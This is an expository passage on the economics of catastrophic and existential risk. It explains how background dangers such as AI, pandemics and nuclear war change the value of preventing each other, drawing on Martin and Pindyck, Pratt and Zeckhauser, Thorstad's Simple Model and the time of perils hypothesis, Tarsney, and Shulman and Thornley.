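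The risk of pausing rises steeply with capability. By the end of Gan's full-speed scenario, the hazard from running the newest system is about 0.6 a month, so a one-month pause just before the finish would carry more than a 40% chance of catastrophe. For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom instead favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The disagreement is over whether an AI that exists but is not yet in wide use can already cause a catastrophe. If developers can contain it, a late pause adds little risk and lets them study the system they are worried about. Otherwise, most of the waiting should happen before anyone builds it.

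## Can a second danger make it more worthwhile to prevent the first?

Under the product rule, the risk from AI lowers the value of preventing nuclear war, because an AI catastrophe could leave nobody to benefit. When people would survive both catastrophes, one danger can instead raise the value of preventing the other. A society already impoverished by a pandemic has less left to lose in a war, but each further loss hurts it more. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that, on the assumptions economists usually make, the greater harm from each loss outweighs having less to lose, so society should be willing to pay more to prevent one catastrophe when others also threaten it.

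Willingness to pay here means the largest share of its consumption that society would give up, now and forever, to eliminate a danger. It measures the benefit of prevention but not its cost. In the main model, each catastrophe permanently cuts consumption by some fraction, but society survives, so the same kind of catastrophe can happen again.

### Two catastrophes that each halve consumption

Martin and Pindyck begin with a simpler example. Consumption is 1 today and would also be 1 at a later date without catastrophes. Two catastrophes are certain to strike then unless society prevents them. Each halves consumption, so together they reduce it to a quarter. Welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, so the first halving lowers it from −1 to −2 and the second from −2 to −4.

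If society prevents neither catastrophe, its total welfare over the two periods is −1 − 4 = −5. If it gives up a share w of its consumption in both periods to prevent one catastrophe, its welfare is −3/(1 − w). This equals −5 when w is 0.40, so society would pay up to 40% of its consumption. If the other catastrophe had never been a threat, welfare would be −3 without prevention and −2/(1 − w) with it. These are equal when w is about 0.33, so the second danger raises the most society would pay to prevent the first from 33% to 40% of its consumption.

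Society would pay 60% to prevent both catastrophes, not 80%. After giving up 40% to prevent the first, it would give up only a third of what remains to prevent the second, the same share it would have paid if the second had been the only danger. These two projects are substitutes because carrying out one makes the other less valuable, whereas cuts in independent existential risks are complements.

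Suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption.

| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society does best by preventing exactly one of the two catastrophes, and it doesn't matter which. But an analyst who assessed the projects separately would approve both, since each is worth 40% and costs 35%.

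This second result holds only when the projects are very expensive. In the example, preventing only one catastrophe is best when each project costs between 33% and 40% of consumption. Below that range society should prevent both, and nuclear treaties and AI safety research cost far less than a third of the world's consumption. The rise in value from 33% to 40% doesn't depend on what the projects cost.

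### The condition on risk aversion

The second catastrophe has two opposite effects on the value of preventing the first. It shrinks the loss from the first, because halving an economy of 0.5 destroys 0.25 units of consumption, compared with 0.5 units for an economy of 1. But it also makes people poorer, so each unit they lose matters more.

The balance depends on relative risk aversion, written η. When consumption halves, an extra unit of it becomes 2^η times as valuable. The example uses η = 2, so a unit is worth four times as much to people who consume half as much. The results for other values of η follow.

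| η | Willingness to pay with no other danger | Willingness to pay with the other danger present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 17% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 33% | 40% |
| 3 | 37% | 46% |

The second danger raises the value of preventing the first if η is greater than 1, and lowers it if η is less than 1. Martin and Pindyck assume that η is greater than 1, because research in finance and macroeconomics usually puts it between 2 and 5.

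The top row works like the product rule. When η is 0, a unit of consumption is worth the same to rich and poor, and the welfare lost to one catastrophe halves if the other also strikes. Nothing offsets this discount with extinction risks either, because extinction leaves no poorer survivors to whom a further loss would matter more.

### Why the best single project can be the wrong place to start

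In the full model, catastrophes strike at random, and society can choose to prevent any combination of them. Martin and Pindyck sum up their rule for choosing as "benefits add, costs multiply". When η is 2, the benefit of preventing a catastrophe is w/(1 − w), where w is the willingness to pay for that project alone. To score a combination, society adds up the benefits of its projects, adds 1, and multiplies the total by the share of consumption left after paying for them all. A combination that scores 1.33 is as good as a permanent 33% rise in consumption with no catastrophes prevented.

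In one example with three catastrophes, society would pay up to 50% of its consumption to prevent the first, and preventing it would cost 33%. Society would pay up to 37.5% to prevent either of the other two, which would cost 20% each to prevent.

| Catastrophes prevented | 1 + total benefit | Share of consumption left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the cheaper two | 1.6 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| The first | 2.0 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
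| The first and one other | 2.6 | 0.53 | 1.39 |
| All three | 3.2 | 0.43 | 1.37 |
| The cheaper two | 2.2 | 0.64 | 1.41 |

A government would do better to prevent the second and third catastrophes and leave the first alone than to choose projects one at a time, starting with the best. Preventing those two costs slightly more than preventing the first, 36% of consumption compared with 33%, but brings a larger benefit. A government choosing one at a time would prevent the first catastrophe, add one of the others, and then stop, because adding the remaining one would lower the score.

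Small projects can cause the same problem if there are enough of them. Suppose society faces many minor catastrophes, and preventing each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. Society should prevent about 17 if η is 2, and about 9 if η is 3. After that, the accumulated cost has made people poor enough that the next project isn't worth it.

### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven real dangers, using numbers they stress are rough. For nuclear terrorism, for example, they average one author's estimate of a 50% chance of an attack on the United States within ten years with others' estimate of 5%.

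| Catastrophe | Average gap between events | Cost of prevention | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Willingness to pay, η = 4 | Worth preventing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 50 years | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 25 years | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | Yes |
| Floods | 6 years | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 7 years | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | Only if η = 2 |
| Bioterrorism | 25 years | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | Only if η = 2 |
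| Climate catastrophe | 250 years | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | Only if η = 4 |
| Earthquakes | 33 years | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | No |

Every project alone is worth more than it costs, yet society should not carry out all seven at either value of η in the table. Preventing all seven is best only if η is low and society discounts future welfare at a low rate. The climate catastrophe is rare but would cut consumption by 20% on average, so its importance rises steeply with η. Bioterrorism is ten times as frequent, but each attack would cut consumption by only about 3%.

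Choosing the right combination of projects matters less here than it appears from the table. If η is 2, the best five projects are worth about as much as a permanent 28% rise in consumption, and all seven are worth about 27%. Background risk makes a larger difference. With the same figures, society would pay 6.3% of consumption to prevent nuclear terrorism if it were the only danger, so the other six dangers raise the value of preventing it by more than a third.

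Martin and Pindyck note that nuclear war could happen more than once, but leave it out of these calculations because they consider it much less likely than the seven dangers in the table. They also have to assume that catastrophes destroying nearly all consumption are very rare, because otherwise expected welfare in the model becomes infinitely negative.

### Catastrophes that kill

The 2015 calculations convert deaths into lost consumption, so a pandemic that kills 3.5% of people counts as a 17.5% fall in everyone's consumption. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) models deaths directly. Its two dangers are a pandemic that kills some people but leaves the survivors no poorer, and a severe economic slump that kills nobody.

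Martin and Pindyck value deaths using the "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from how much people pay to avoid small risks of dying. If someone would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Martin and Pindyck set this value at seven times a person's lifetime consumption. If η is 2, a death is then as bad as an 88% cut in a living person's consumption.

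With η at 3 and the more cautious estimates of the risks, each danger again raises the value of preventing the other. Society would pay around 10% of its consumption to eliminate pandemics and 23% to eliminate slumps. The first figure would be about a third lower if there were no slumps, and the second about an eighth lower if there were no pandemics.

The effect of slumps on the value of preventing pandemics is open to question. The model assumes that a life is worth a fixed multiple of consumption. If η is 2 and consumption halves, a life is worth half as many units of consumption, but each unit matters four times as much, so a death causes twice the loss of welfare. It is at least as natural to think that people lose less by dying when their lives have become worse. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, find that, under reasonable assumptions,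 financial risks reduce what a person will pay for a lower chance of dying.

In the later model, a second danger can make preventing the first more worthwhile only by making people poorer, as a slump does. A second danger that kills people makes it less worthwhile, because total welfare is proportional to the number of people alive. Suppose each of two dangers would kill half of a population of 100. Preventing one saves 50 people if the other doesn't strike, but only 25 if it does. The product rule's discount therefore applies again, even though humanity survives.

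The value of a statistical life also becomes unreliable when a danger threatens everyone. Multiplying it by the US population gives about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's GDP over the next 40 years. Martin and Pindyck defend using the measure for pandemics because even a severe one gives each person only a small chance of dying, but that defence doesn't cover extinction.

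### The "dead-anyway" effect

A person who might die of several causes is in a similar position to humanity facing several catastrophic risks. In *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) argue that people at high risk of death will often pay more for the same reduction in that risk, because they will probably die anyway and then have little use for the money. They call this the dead-anyway effect.

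Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun illustrates how other dangers can make it more worthwhile to prevent one. Suppose a player has no use for money after death and wants to maximise the chance of survival multiplied by the wealth left over. Removing the only bullet raises the chance of survival from 5/6 to 1, so it is worth a sixth of the player's wealth. Removing one of four bullets raises it from 1/3 to 1/2 and is worth a third, although most people would pay more to remove the only bullet. Each removal adds 1/6 to the chance of survival, but giving up money matters less to the player facing four bullets, who is more likely to die before spending it.

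A "high-payment" effect works in the opposite direction. Someone who bears a large risk alone must also pay alone to reduce it, and each further dollar is harder to give up. In Pratt and Zeckhauser's example, a community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to avoid a tenth of an expected death, but one person facing the whole 10% risk would be unlikely to pay that much.

Eeckhoudt and Hammitt find that a separate background risk of death reduces what a person will pay to lower a specific risk. A high risk of cancer therefore makes it less worthwhile to prevent heart disease, although the dead-anyway effect might seem to suggest the opposite. The two cases differ because removing a bullet lowers the player's total chance of dying by one sixth in both games, while taking a percentage point off the risk of heart disease lowers the total by less than a point if cancer might kill the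 patient anyway.

The standard formula for the value of a statistical life, given in Eeckhoudt and Hammitt's *Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk* (2001), divides the benefit of being alive rather than dead by the expected value of one more dollar. Suppose a patient has a 1% risk of dying of heart disease and an independent 25% risk of dying of cancer. The cancer risk cuts the benefit of heart treatment by a quarter, as under the product rule. It also lowers the expected value of one more dollar, by an amount that depends on how much a dollar left to heirs is worth.

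| Value of a dollar after death, compared with a dollar in life | Effect of the cancer risk on willingness to pay for heart treatment |
|---|---|
| The same | 25% lower |
| Half | 14% lower |
| Nothing | No change |

The dead-anyway effect can therefore cancel the product rule's discount but can't reverse it. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt conclude that background risks can matter a great deal when they are large but are negligible when small.

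Insurance weakens the effect further. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) points out that Pratt and Zeckhauser's explanation assumes there are no annuities or life insurance. An annuity lets people give up money they would leave behind in return for more income while they live, so a high risk of death no longer means they lose little by spending their money.

Pratt and Zeckhauser also advise governments to correct for the effect when they spend public money. A dying patient may be willing to spend everything on a small chance of a cure, but the taxpayers who would fund it mostly expect to live. The case for this correction is weaker when one danger threatens everyone. If AI causes human extinction, money saved for the next century will be useless to everyone. Someone choosing between a nuclear treaty and a fund for the people of 2150 should discount both by a quarter for the 25% risk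 from AI, which leaves the comparison unchanged. If the alternative is a hospital that saves lives this year, only the treaty loses a quarter of its value.

### Which model fits a nuclear war?

The right model depends on what both the war and the other danger would do. Suppose a nuclear war would halve consumption, and we count only the poverty it would cause. If η is 2, preventing the war is worth 1 unit of welfare in an otherwise unharmed world. Now suppose there is also a 25% chance that a second danger strikes before the war.

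| What the second danger would do | Value of preventing the war if the second danger strikes | Expected value of preventing the war |
|---|---|---|
| Halve consumption | 2 | 1.25 |
| Halve both population and consumption | 1 | 1 |
| Kill half the population and leave survivors no poorer | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0.75 |

Martin and Pindyck's approach suits a war that would leave survivors, when the other dangers would too. A risk of economic collapse, for example, makes preventing the war more valuable. But a risk of extinction from AI makes preventing it less valuable, even if the war would kill few people.

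A nuclear war could be existential, or it could leave a civilisation that eventually recovers. Suppose one war in ten would be existential. The product rule applies to that war, while the economists' model applies to the poverty and deaths caused by the other nine. If we accept Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives and simply add up lives, the existential war accounts for nearly all the expected loss. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, the other nine matter far more, and so does the background risk of pandemics and slumps.

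Treating extinction as a very large fall in consumption gives absurd results. Suppose two catastrophes are certain to strike, and each destroys 99% of consumption. In the two-period example, society should give up 99% of its consumption to prevent one of them, because this would raise later consumption from 0.0001 to 0.01, not counting the cost of prevention. If each catastrophe would instead kill everyone, preventing only one would achieve nothing.

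## How do dangers in later centuries change the value of reducing a risk now?

Surviving this century is worth more if humanity is also likely to survive the next. The treaty that halves the nuclear risk raises the chance of reaching 2100 by 0.375 percentage points, but if every later century is as dangerous as this one, the civilisation it saves probably won't last long. Later dangers can lower the treaty's value by far more than this century's other dangers do.

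### The Simple Model

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad credits Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski with a model of how later dangers affect the value of reducing risk now. Thorstad developed it further in *High risk, low reward* (2023) and calls it the Simple Model. The model assumes that every century carries the same risk, r, and that each century humanity survives has the same value, v. It also assumes that every catastrophe is extinction, so nothing of value follows.

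If a century counts only when humanity reaches the end of it, the product rule gives the expected value of the future as

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. If the risk is 0.1%, the future is worth 999v.

To value a cut in this century's risk, suppose that humanity survives the century. It has gained v, and it faces the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. These add up to v/r, which is the prize for surviving. An absolute reduction of d makes humanity more likely to win that prize by d, so

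value of an absolute reduction = d × v/r

If the risk is 20% per century, surviving this century is worth 5v, so reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v. If the risk is 1% per century, surviving this century is worth 100v, and the same reduction is worth v.

If every century has value v and carries the same risk r, the expected value of the future after surviving this century is v/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f × r, so the cut is worth f × r × v/r = fv. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of value, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The cut removes more percentage points when the risk is high, but the expected future is then shorter because later centuries are also more dangerous.

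Eliminating this century's risk entirely is therefore worth exactly v. Thorstad uses this result to argue against the "astronomical value thesis", the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value. But v is still large. If a century contains ten billion lives, reducing a 20% risk by one percentage point is worth 500 million lives. At $5,000 per life, GiveWell's rough estimate for bed nets, that reduction would justify spending $2.5 trillion.

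The model also leads to what Thorstad calls a dialectical flip. People who want more spent on existential risk often argue that the risk is very high, but a higher r makes each percentage point of risk reduction less valuable. The flip disappears if a given sum removes the same fraction of the risk at any level, since r then cancels out. Thorstad accepts that risks may be harder to reduce when they are already low. That could support the case for cutting total risk, but it doesn't support the case for work on nuclear war when the high risk comes from AI, because more dangerous AI doesn't make nuclear war easier to prevent.

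### How AI risk lowers the value of nuclear work twice

Let pₐ be the AI risk in each century and r the total risk from AI and nuclear war together. If a treaty cuts this century's nuclear risk by dₙ, the cut is worth

dₙ × (1 − pₐ) × v/r

The factor 1 − pₐ is the discount from the product rule. AI risk in later centuries also reduces the value of surviving this century, v/r, by making r larger.

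If the risks in the running example, 25% from AI and 1% from nuclear war, recur in every century, the total risk is 25.75% per century and the prize is 3.88v. Cutting this century's nuclear risk by one percentage point is then worth 0.01 × 0.75 × 3.88v, or 0.029v. Without the AI risk, the total risk would be 1% per century, the prize would be 100v, and the same cut would be worth v, about 34 times as much. This century's AI risk reduces the value by a quarter, and the smaller prize reduces what remains by 96%.

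| AI risk per century | Share of the nuclear gain left after this century's AI risk | Prize for surviving the century | Value of one point off the nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100v | 1.00v |
| 1% | 99% | 50v | 0.50v |
| 10% | 90% | 9.2v | 0.083v |
| 25% | 75% | 3.9v | 0.029v |
| 50% | 50% | 2.0v | 0.010v |

Even an AI risk of 1% per century halves the value of reducing nuclear risk, although it lowers the gain within this century by only 1%. This weakens Vasco Grilo's case for simply adding risks when each is below 10%, because small recurring risks still determine how much surviving the century is worth.

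Later dangers also reduce the value of AI safety work, because a civilisation that survives AI in this century must survive it again in the next. Reducing this century's AI risk by one point is worth 0.038v, which is still 1.32 times the value of reducing the nuclear risk by one point. Later dangers therefore don't change the choice between the two programmes, but they make both less valuable relative to something like a hospital, whose benefits come sooner.

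With ten billion lives per century, the treaty is worth about 146 million lives in expectation, roughly four times what it would be worth if survival secured only one century. This assumes that AI is as dangerous in the fiftieth century as in this one, which is hard to believe of a transition risk. If the risk falls over time, surviving this century is worth much more.

### If later centuries are worth more, or less

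Later centuries may hold more people, living longer and better lives. *High risk, low reward* considers two patterns of growth. If value grows linearly, the Nth century is worth Nv, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r. If value grows quadratically, the Nth century is worth N²v, and the same cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

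| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | about 5 million v |

Growth makes every cut in risk more valuable, but it also makes that value depend more on the level of risk. Raising r from 0.2% to 20% divides the value of the cut by 100 under linear growth and by 11,100 under quadratic growth. These growth patterns give the cut an astronomical value only for someone who thinks the risk is low.

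Exponential growth in value would change this result. If r is 20% and value grows by at least 25% per century, about 0.22% a year, the expected value of the future is infinite, because value grows at least as fast as the chance of survival shrinks. Such growth is normal in economics, but the philosopher Christian Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) that economists mean growth in consumption, and welfare usually rises more slowly than consumption. Exponential growth in resources also can't continue forever, because a civilisation that spreads no faster than light can reach a volume of space that grows at most with the cube of time.

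The value of a century could also fall. Thorstad cites a projection by the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. If value depends on the number of lives, even certain survival would then be worth at most about three centuries of ten billion lives each. That is less than the five centuries at stake under a 20% risk, so the shrinking population would limit the value of survival more than later catastrophes would. Nobody can confidently forecast fertility that far ahead, but the projection is a reason not to assume that growth will make up for background risk.

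### Reductions that last

The results so far concern actions that affect only this century. An institution or treaty might last longer. Removing all existential risk for N centuries is worth Nv, so even three completely safe centuries would add only 3v. If an action cuts the risk by a fraction f in every century forever, its value is

f/(1 − f) × v/r

At a risk of 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth 0.56v and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45v. The value grows without limit as the permanent cut approaches 100%, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could permanently remove all existential risk.

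Permanent cuts make the two risks in the running example interact much more strongly. Ending the nuclear danger for this century alone is worth 0.029v. Ending it forever is worth only four times as much, 0.117v, because AI would still cause a catastrophe in the fourth century on average. Ending the AI danger forever is worth 96v, which is 825 times the value of ending the nuclear danger forever. The ratio is only 33 when each danger is ended for a single century. In the model, ending both dangers forever secures an infinite future, even though ending the nuclear danger alone adds hardly anything.

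### What a tiny cut in cumulative risk requires

Bostrom argues that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, since 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ future lives is 10⁸ lives. Thorstad considers this misleading, though not strictly false. The reduction has to be in the cumulative risk over ten million centuries to secure all those lives.

At a risk of 20% per century, the chance of surviving a billion years has nearly a million zeros after the decimal point. Raising that chance to 10⁻⁸ would require keeping the risk at about 1.8 in a million per century for the whole billion years, which is about 100,000 times lower than 20%. (Thorstad's figure of 1.6 in a million is slightly too low.) The first "mistake" Thorstad describes is treating this seemingly tiny reduction in cumulative risk as something people alive now could bring about.

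Later generations would have to cooperate to keep the average risk low. If this generation runs a 10% risk of catastrophe and the target is an average of one in a million per generation, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. Each would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and none could punish a careless successor.

Bostrom's 10¹⁶ expected lives shrink to four billion if the risk in each century is 20%, and to about 100 billion if it is 1%. Thorstad makes the same correction to an estimate of 10³⁶ lives for a civilisation that fills the Milky Way, which leaves 4 × 10²⁵ at a risk of 20%. That is still astronomical, because a single century would contain 10²⁵ lives. The Simple Model limits how many centuries' worth of value survival can have, so the case against astronomical value also depends on each century's value staying within a modest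 multiple of this century's.

### The cost of preventing an engineered pandemic

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated the cost of saving a year of life by preventing human extinction from disease. They assumed that spending $250 billion would bring the world's health systems up to international standards for a century and cut the extinction risk from biological threats by 1% in relative terms. They put the loss from extinction at 10¹⁶ years of life, based on a population of ten billion lasting somewhat over a million years.

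The risk estimates came from three methods. The first was a 2008 survey of participants at a conference on catastrophic risk, whose median estimates of extinction by 2100 were 0.05% for a natural pandemic and 2% for an engineered one. The second combined the chance that research on dangerous pathogens causes a pandemic with an assumption that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be existential. The third extrapolated from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks.

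Thorstad objects that the 10¹⁶ life-years are at stake only if nothing else ends humanity first. The table gives his corrected costs for a total existential risk of 20% per century.

| Basis of the risk estimate | Original cost per life-year | Cost if the 1% cut applies in every century | Cost if it applies only in this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.125–5 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 |
| Pathogen research | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million |
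| Past death tolls | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

The original estimate is based on gaining 10,000 centuries by avoiding extinction. If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the gain is only five centuries on average, so reducing the risk in this century alone costs 2,000 times as much per life-year as originally estimated. Reducing the risk in every century is worth about five times as much as reducing it in this one alone, which brings the cost per life-year down to 400 times the original estimate.

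These factors should apply to every row, but the upper ends in the first row are too low. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used 0.05% as their lowest survey figure, while Thorstad's 2023 working paper has 0.5%. With the original figure, his formulas give $50–2,000 and $250–10,000. (The journal *Ethics* accepted Thorstad's paper after the working version.)

The last column is the fairer comparison. Thorstad reads the original calculation as reducing the risk in every century, but the $250 billion pays for only one century of protection, so the third column includes the other 9,999 centuries of protection at no cost.

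Whether the programme is still worthwhile depends on the alternative. Thorstad compares it with the best global health charities, which save a year of life for about $100, and it fails that standard in every row of the last column. Health agencies in rich countries usually consider anything under $100,000 per year of life reasonable, and the programme meets that standard on the survey figures and, narrowly, on past death tolls. With background risk included, the estimates no longer support the claim that biosecurity is thousands of times better than ordinary health spending, but they don't show that a government should refuse to pay for it.

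The correction is much smaller if the total risk is only 1% per century. A permanent cut in risk then costs about the same as in the original estimate, and a cut in this century alone costs 100 times as much.

### How low must the background risk be?

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million to find how low later risks must be for work on existential risk to do more good than an effective health programme. The first is to fund public health programmes in poor countries, which would add 10,000 quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), each equivalent to a year in full health. The second is to fund research that slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.

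Tarsney deliberately assumes a very small effect: spending a million dollars raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of all the work people will do over the next thousand years, so this is equivalent to assuming that all of that work together could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. In the model, humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light after the first thousand years, with a constant annual risk of a catastrophe that ends it.

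On these assumptions, the research does more good if the annual risk is below about 0.000135, or 1.34% per century. Thorstad thinks settlers would spend about a thousand years developing each new planet before moving on. That would slow expansion to a two-hundredth of the speed of light and lower the threshold to 0.145% per century.

The threshold is sharp because the value of an expanding civilisation is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴. If r halves, civilisation lasts twice as long on average and reaches eight times the volume, so its value rises sixteenfold. If humanity never left Earth, the threshold under the same assumptions would be an annual risk of about one in 80 million.

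Thorstad remarks that many writers put the risk above Tarsney's threshold. But the estimates he cites are for this century, and the threshold applies to risks that begin a thousand years from now. Someone could put this century's risk at 20% and still think the later risk will be below the threshold.

The assumed effect of the money is at least as uncertain as the later risk. Tarsney also mentions an estimate that $100 billion could lower extinction risk by one percentage point, which would make the effect of $1 million five million times larger. The research would then be the better choice even if survival secured just one more century on Earth. If the world produces 6 billion QALYs a year, a one in ten million chance of securing a century of them is worth 60,000 QALYs, six times the benefit of the health programme. Tarsney warns against taking any of these estimates too seriously, but with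 a range this wide, the background risk alone can't determine which option is better.

### Counting only people alive today

Background risk in later centuries matters only as far as the case for prevention depends on those centuries. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't count. They consider disasters that kill at least five billion people, whether or not humanity recovers, and propose measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would together cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

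They assume the measures would lower the risk of such a disaster in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below nine billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in the disaster, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion. About $517 billion of that benefit goes to Americans alive today, which is more than the measures cost.

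Later dangers don't enter this calculation, and other dangers in the same decade hardly affect it. Shulman and Thornley put the combined risk of a global catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war at about 1.85% per decade, so under the product rule, the other two risks lower the value of reducing any one of them by less than 2%.

The weak point is the assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which they defend mainly as a low bar, though they think 0.5 points is more realistic. For Americans alive today, the measures break even at about 0.077 points, which is 4% of the decade's risk. If the measures cut that risk by only 1%, the proportion that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed for biological extinction, the total benefit would be about $120 billion, which is less than the measures cost.

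Pandemic measures also account for about 94% of the itemised costs, so we can infer little about AI or nuclear war from the overall result. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for each of those. By their method, $10 billion of nuclear work would pay for itself, counting only the benefits to living Americans, if it lowered the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points. That is a much easier target, but they don't separately estimate how much the nuclear measures would reduce the risk.

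If their assumptions are right, a government can have good reason to prevent catastrophes even if Thorstad is right about the distant future. Their argument doesn't restore the astronomical value thesis, rebut his points about cumulative and background risk, or overturn his comparison with global health charities. Cutting the risk of a disaster that kills five billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected five million lives worldwide, at about $80,000 each. If the cut is 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000 per life, still about three times GiveWell's estimate for bed nets. A donor who counts only people alive today, and values lives equally everywhere, would therefore do better to buy bed nets than to fund the whole package, although the best measures within it could still cost less per life.

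## What does the time of perils hypothesis add to the valuation?

The Simple Model gives low values because every later century in it is as dangerous as this one. Many people who worry about existential risk instead expect a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety, which is called the time of perils hypothesis. If they are right, surviving the next century or two could be worth thousands of centuries instead of four or five.

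The name comes from *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), in which the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined the same story unfolding on many planets. Intelligent life discovers science, which gives it the power to save and take lives on an enormous scale. Some civilisations place limits on themselves and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish.

### What many valuations assume

A valuation can combine a high risk today with an enormous expected future only if the risk falls soon, falls very far and stays low. Critics object that many valuations need this assumption but don't state it.

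Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity estimate took its pandemic risks from a 2008 survey and assumed a future of about 10,000 centuries. According to *High risk, low reward*, the survey's median estimate of total extinction risk by 2100 was 19%. Humanity can expect another 10,000 centuries only if the total risk is about 0.01% per century. Anyone who accepts both the 19% estimate and the 10,000-century future must believe that the risk will fall by a factor of about 1,900.

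Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives requires an even larger fall in risk. If each of the next two centuries carries a 20% risk, the risk must then drop to about 1 in 160,000 per century for the expected number of lives to reach even a hundredth of that figure.

Some writers state the assumption. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes Carl Shulman, who thinks the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. The entry defines the hypothesis only as the view that we live in a period of unusually high risk. That definition is too weak to imply an enormous future, because risk can be unusually high today and still substantial in every later century.

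### Thorstad's model

To model the hypothesis, Thorstad supposes that the risk is r in each of the next N centuries, including this one, and then drops permanently to a post-peril risk of rₛ. Let S be the value of the future once the peril is over. By the same sum as in the Simple Model,

S = v(1 − rₛ)/rₛ

Someone who survives this century gains v and still has N − 1 perilous centuries to get through. The chance of surviving all of those is (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹, so the prize for surviving this century is

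v[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ]/r + (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The first part is the value of the perilous centuries and the second is the value of the safe ones. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f makes humanity more likely to win the prize by f × r, so the cut is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The first part cannot exceed fv, which is the value of the cut in the Simple Model. Any astronomical value must come from the second part, which Thorstad calls the crucial factor. The second part is the product of the extra chance of surviving this century (f × r), the chance of surviving the rest of the time of perils, and the value of the safe future.

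The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

| Post-peril risk per century | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

In the Simple Model the same cut is worth 0.1v. If the peril lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, the cut is worth 16v, or 160 times as much. (Thorstad's text gives this value as 160 centuries, but the formula and table in the same paper give 16.) If the risk falls only to 1%, the cut is worth 1.6v. If the risk falls to 0.1% but the peril lasts twenty centuries, the cut is worth 0.4v. About ten extra centuries of peril cancel out a tenfold fall in the post-peril risk.

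Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day but can expect a long and happy life after the danger passes. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person has a 64% chance of surviving and should work hard to improve those odds. If it lasts a year, the chance of survival is about 1 in 10³⁵, and it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

A short peril also reverses the dialectical flip, in which a higher risk makes prevention less valuable. Suppose the peril lasts two centuries and the risk afterwards is 0.1% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 2v if the risk per century during the peril is 2%, 16v if it is 20% and 25v if it is 50%. Above 50% the value falls again, because humanity probably won't survive the second century. For a peril of N centuries with a low later risk, the value is highest when the risk per century during the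 peril is about 1/N.

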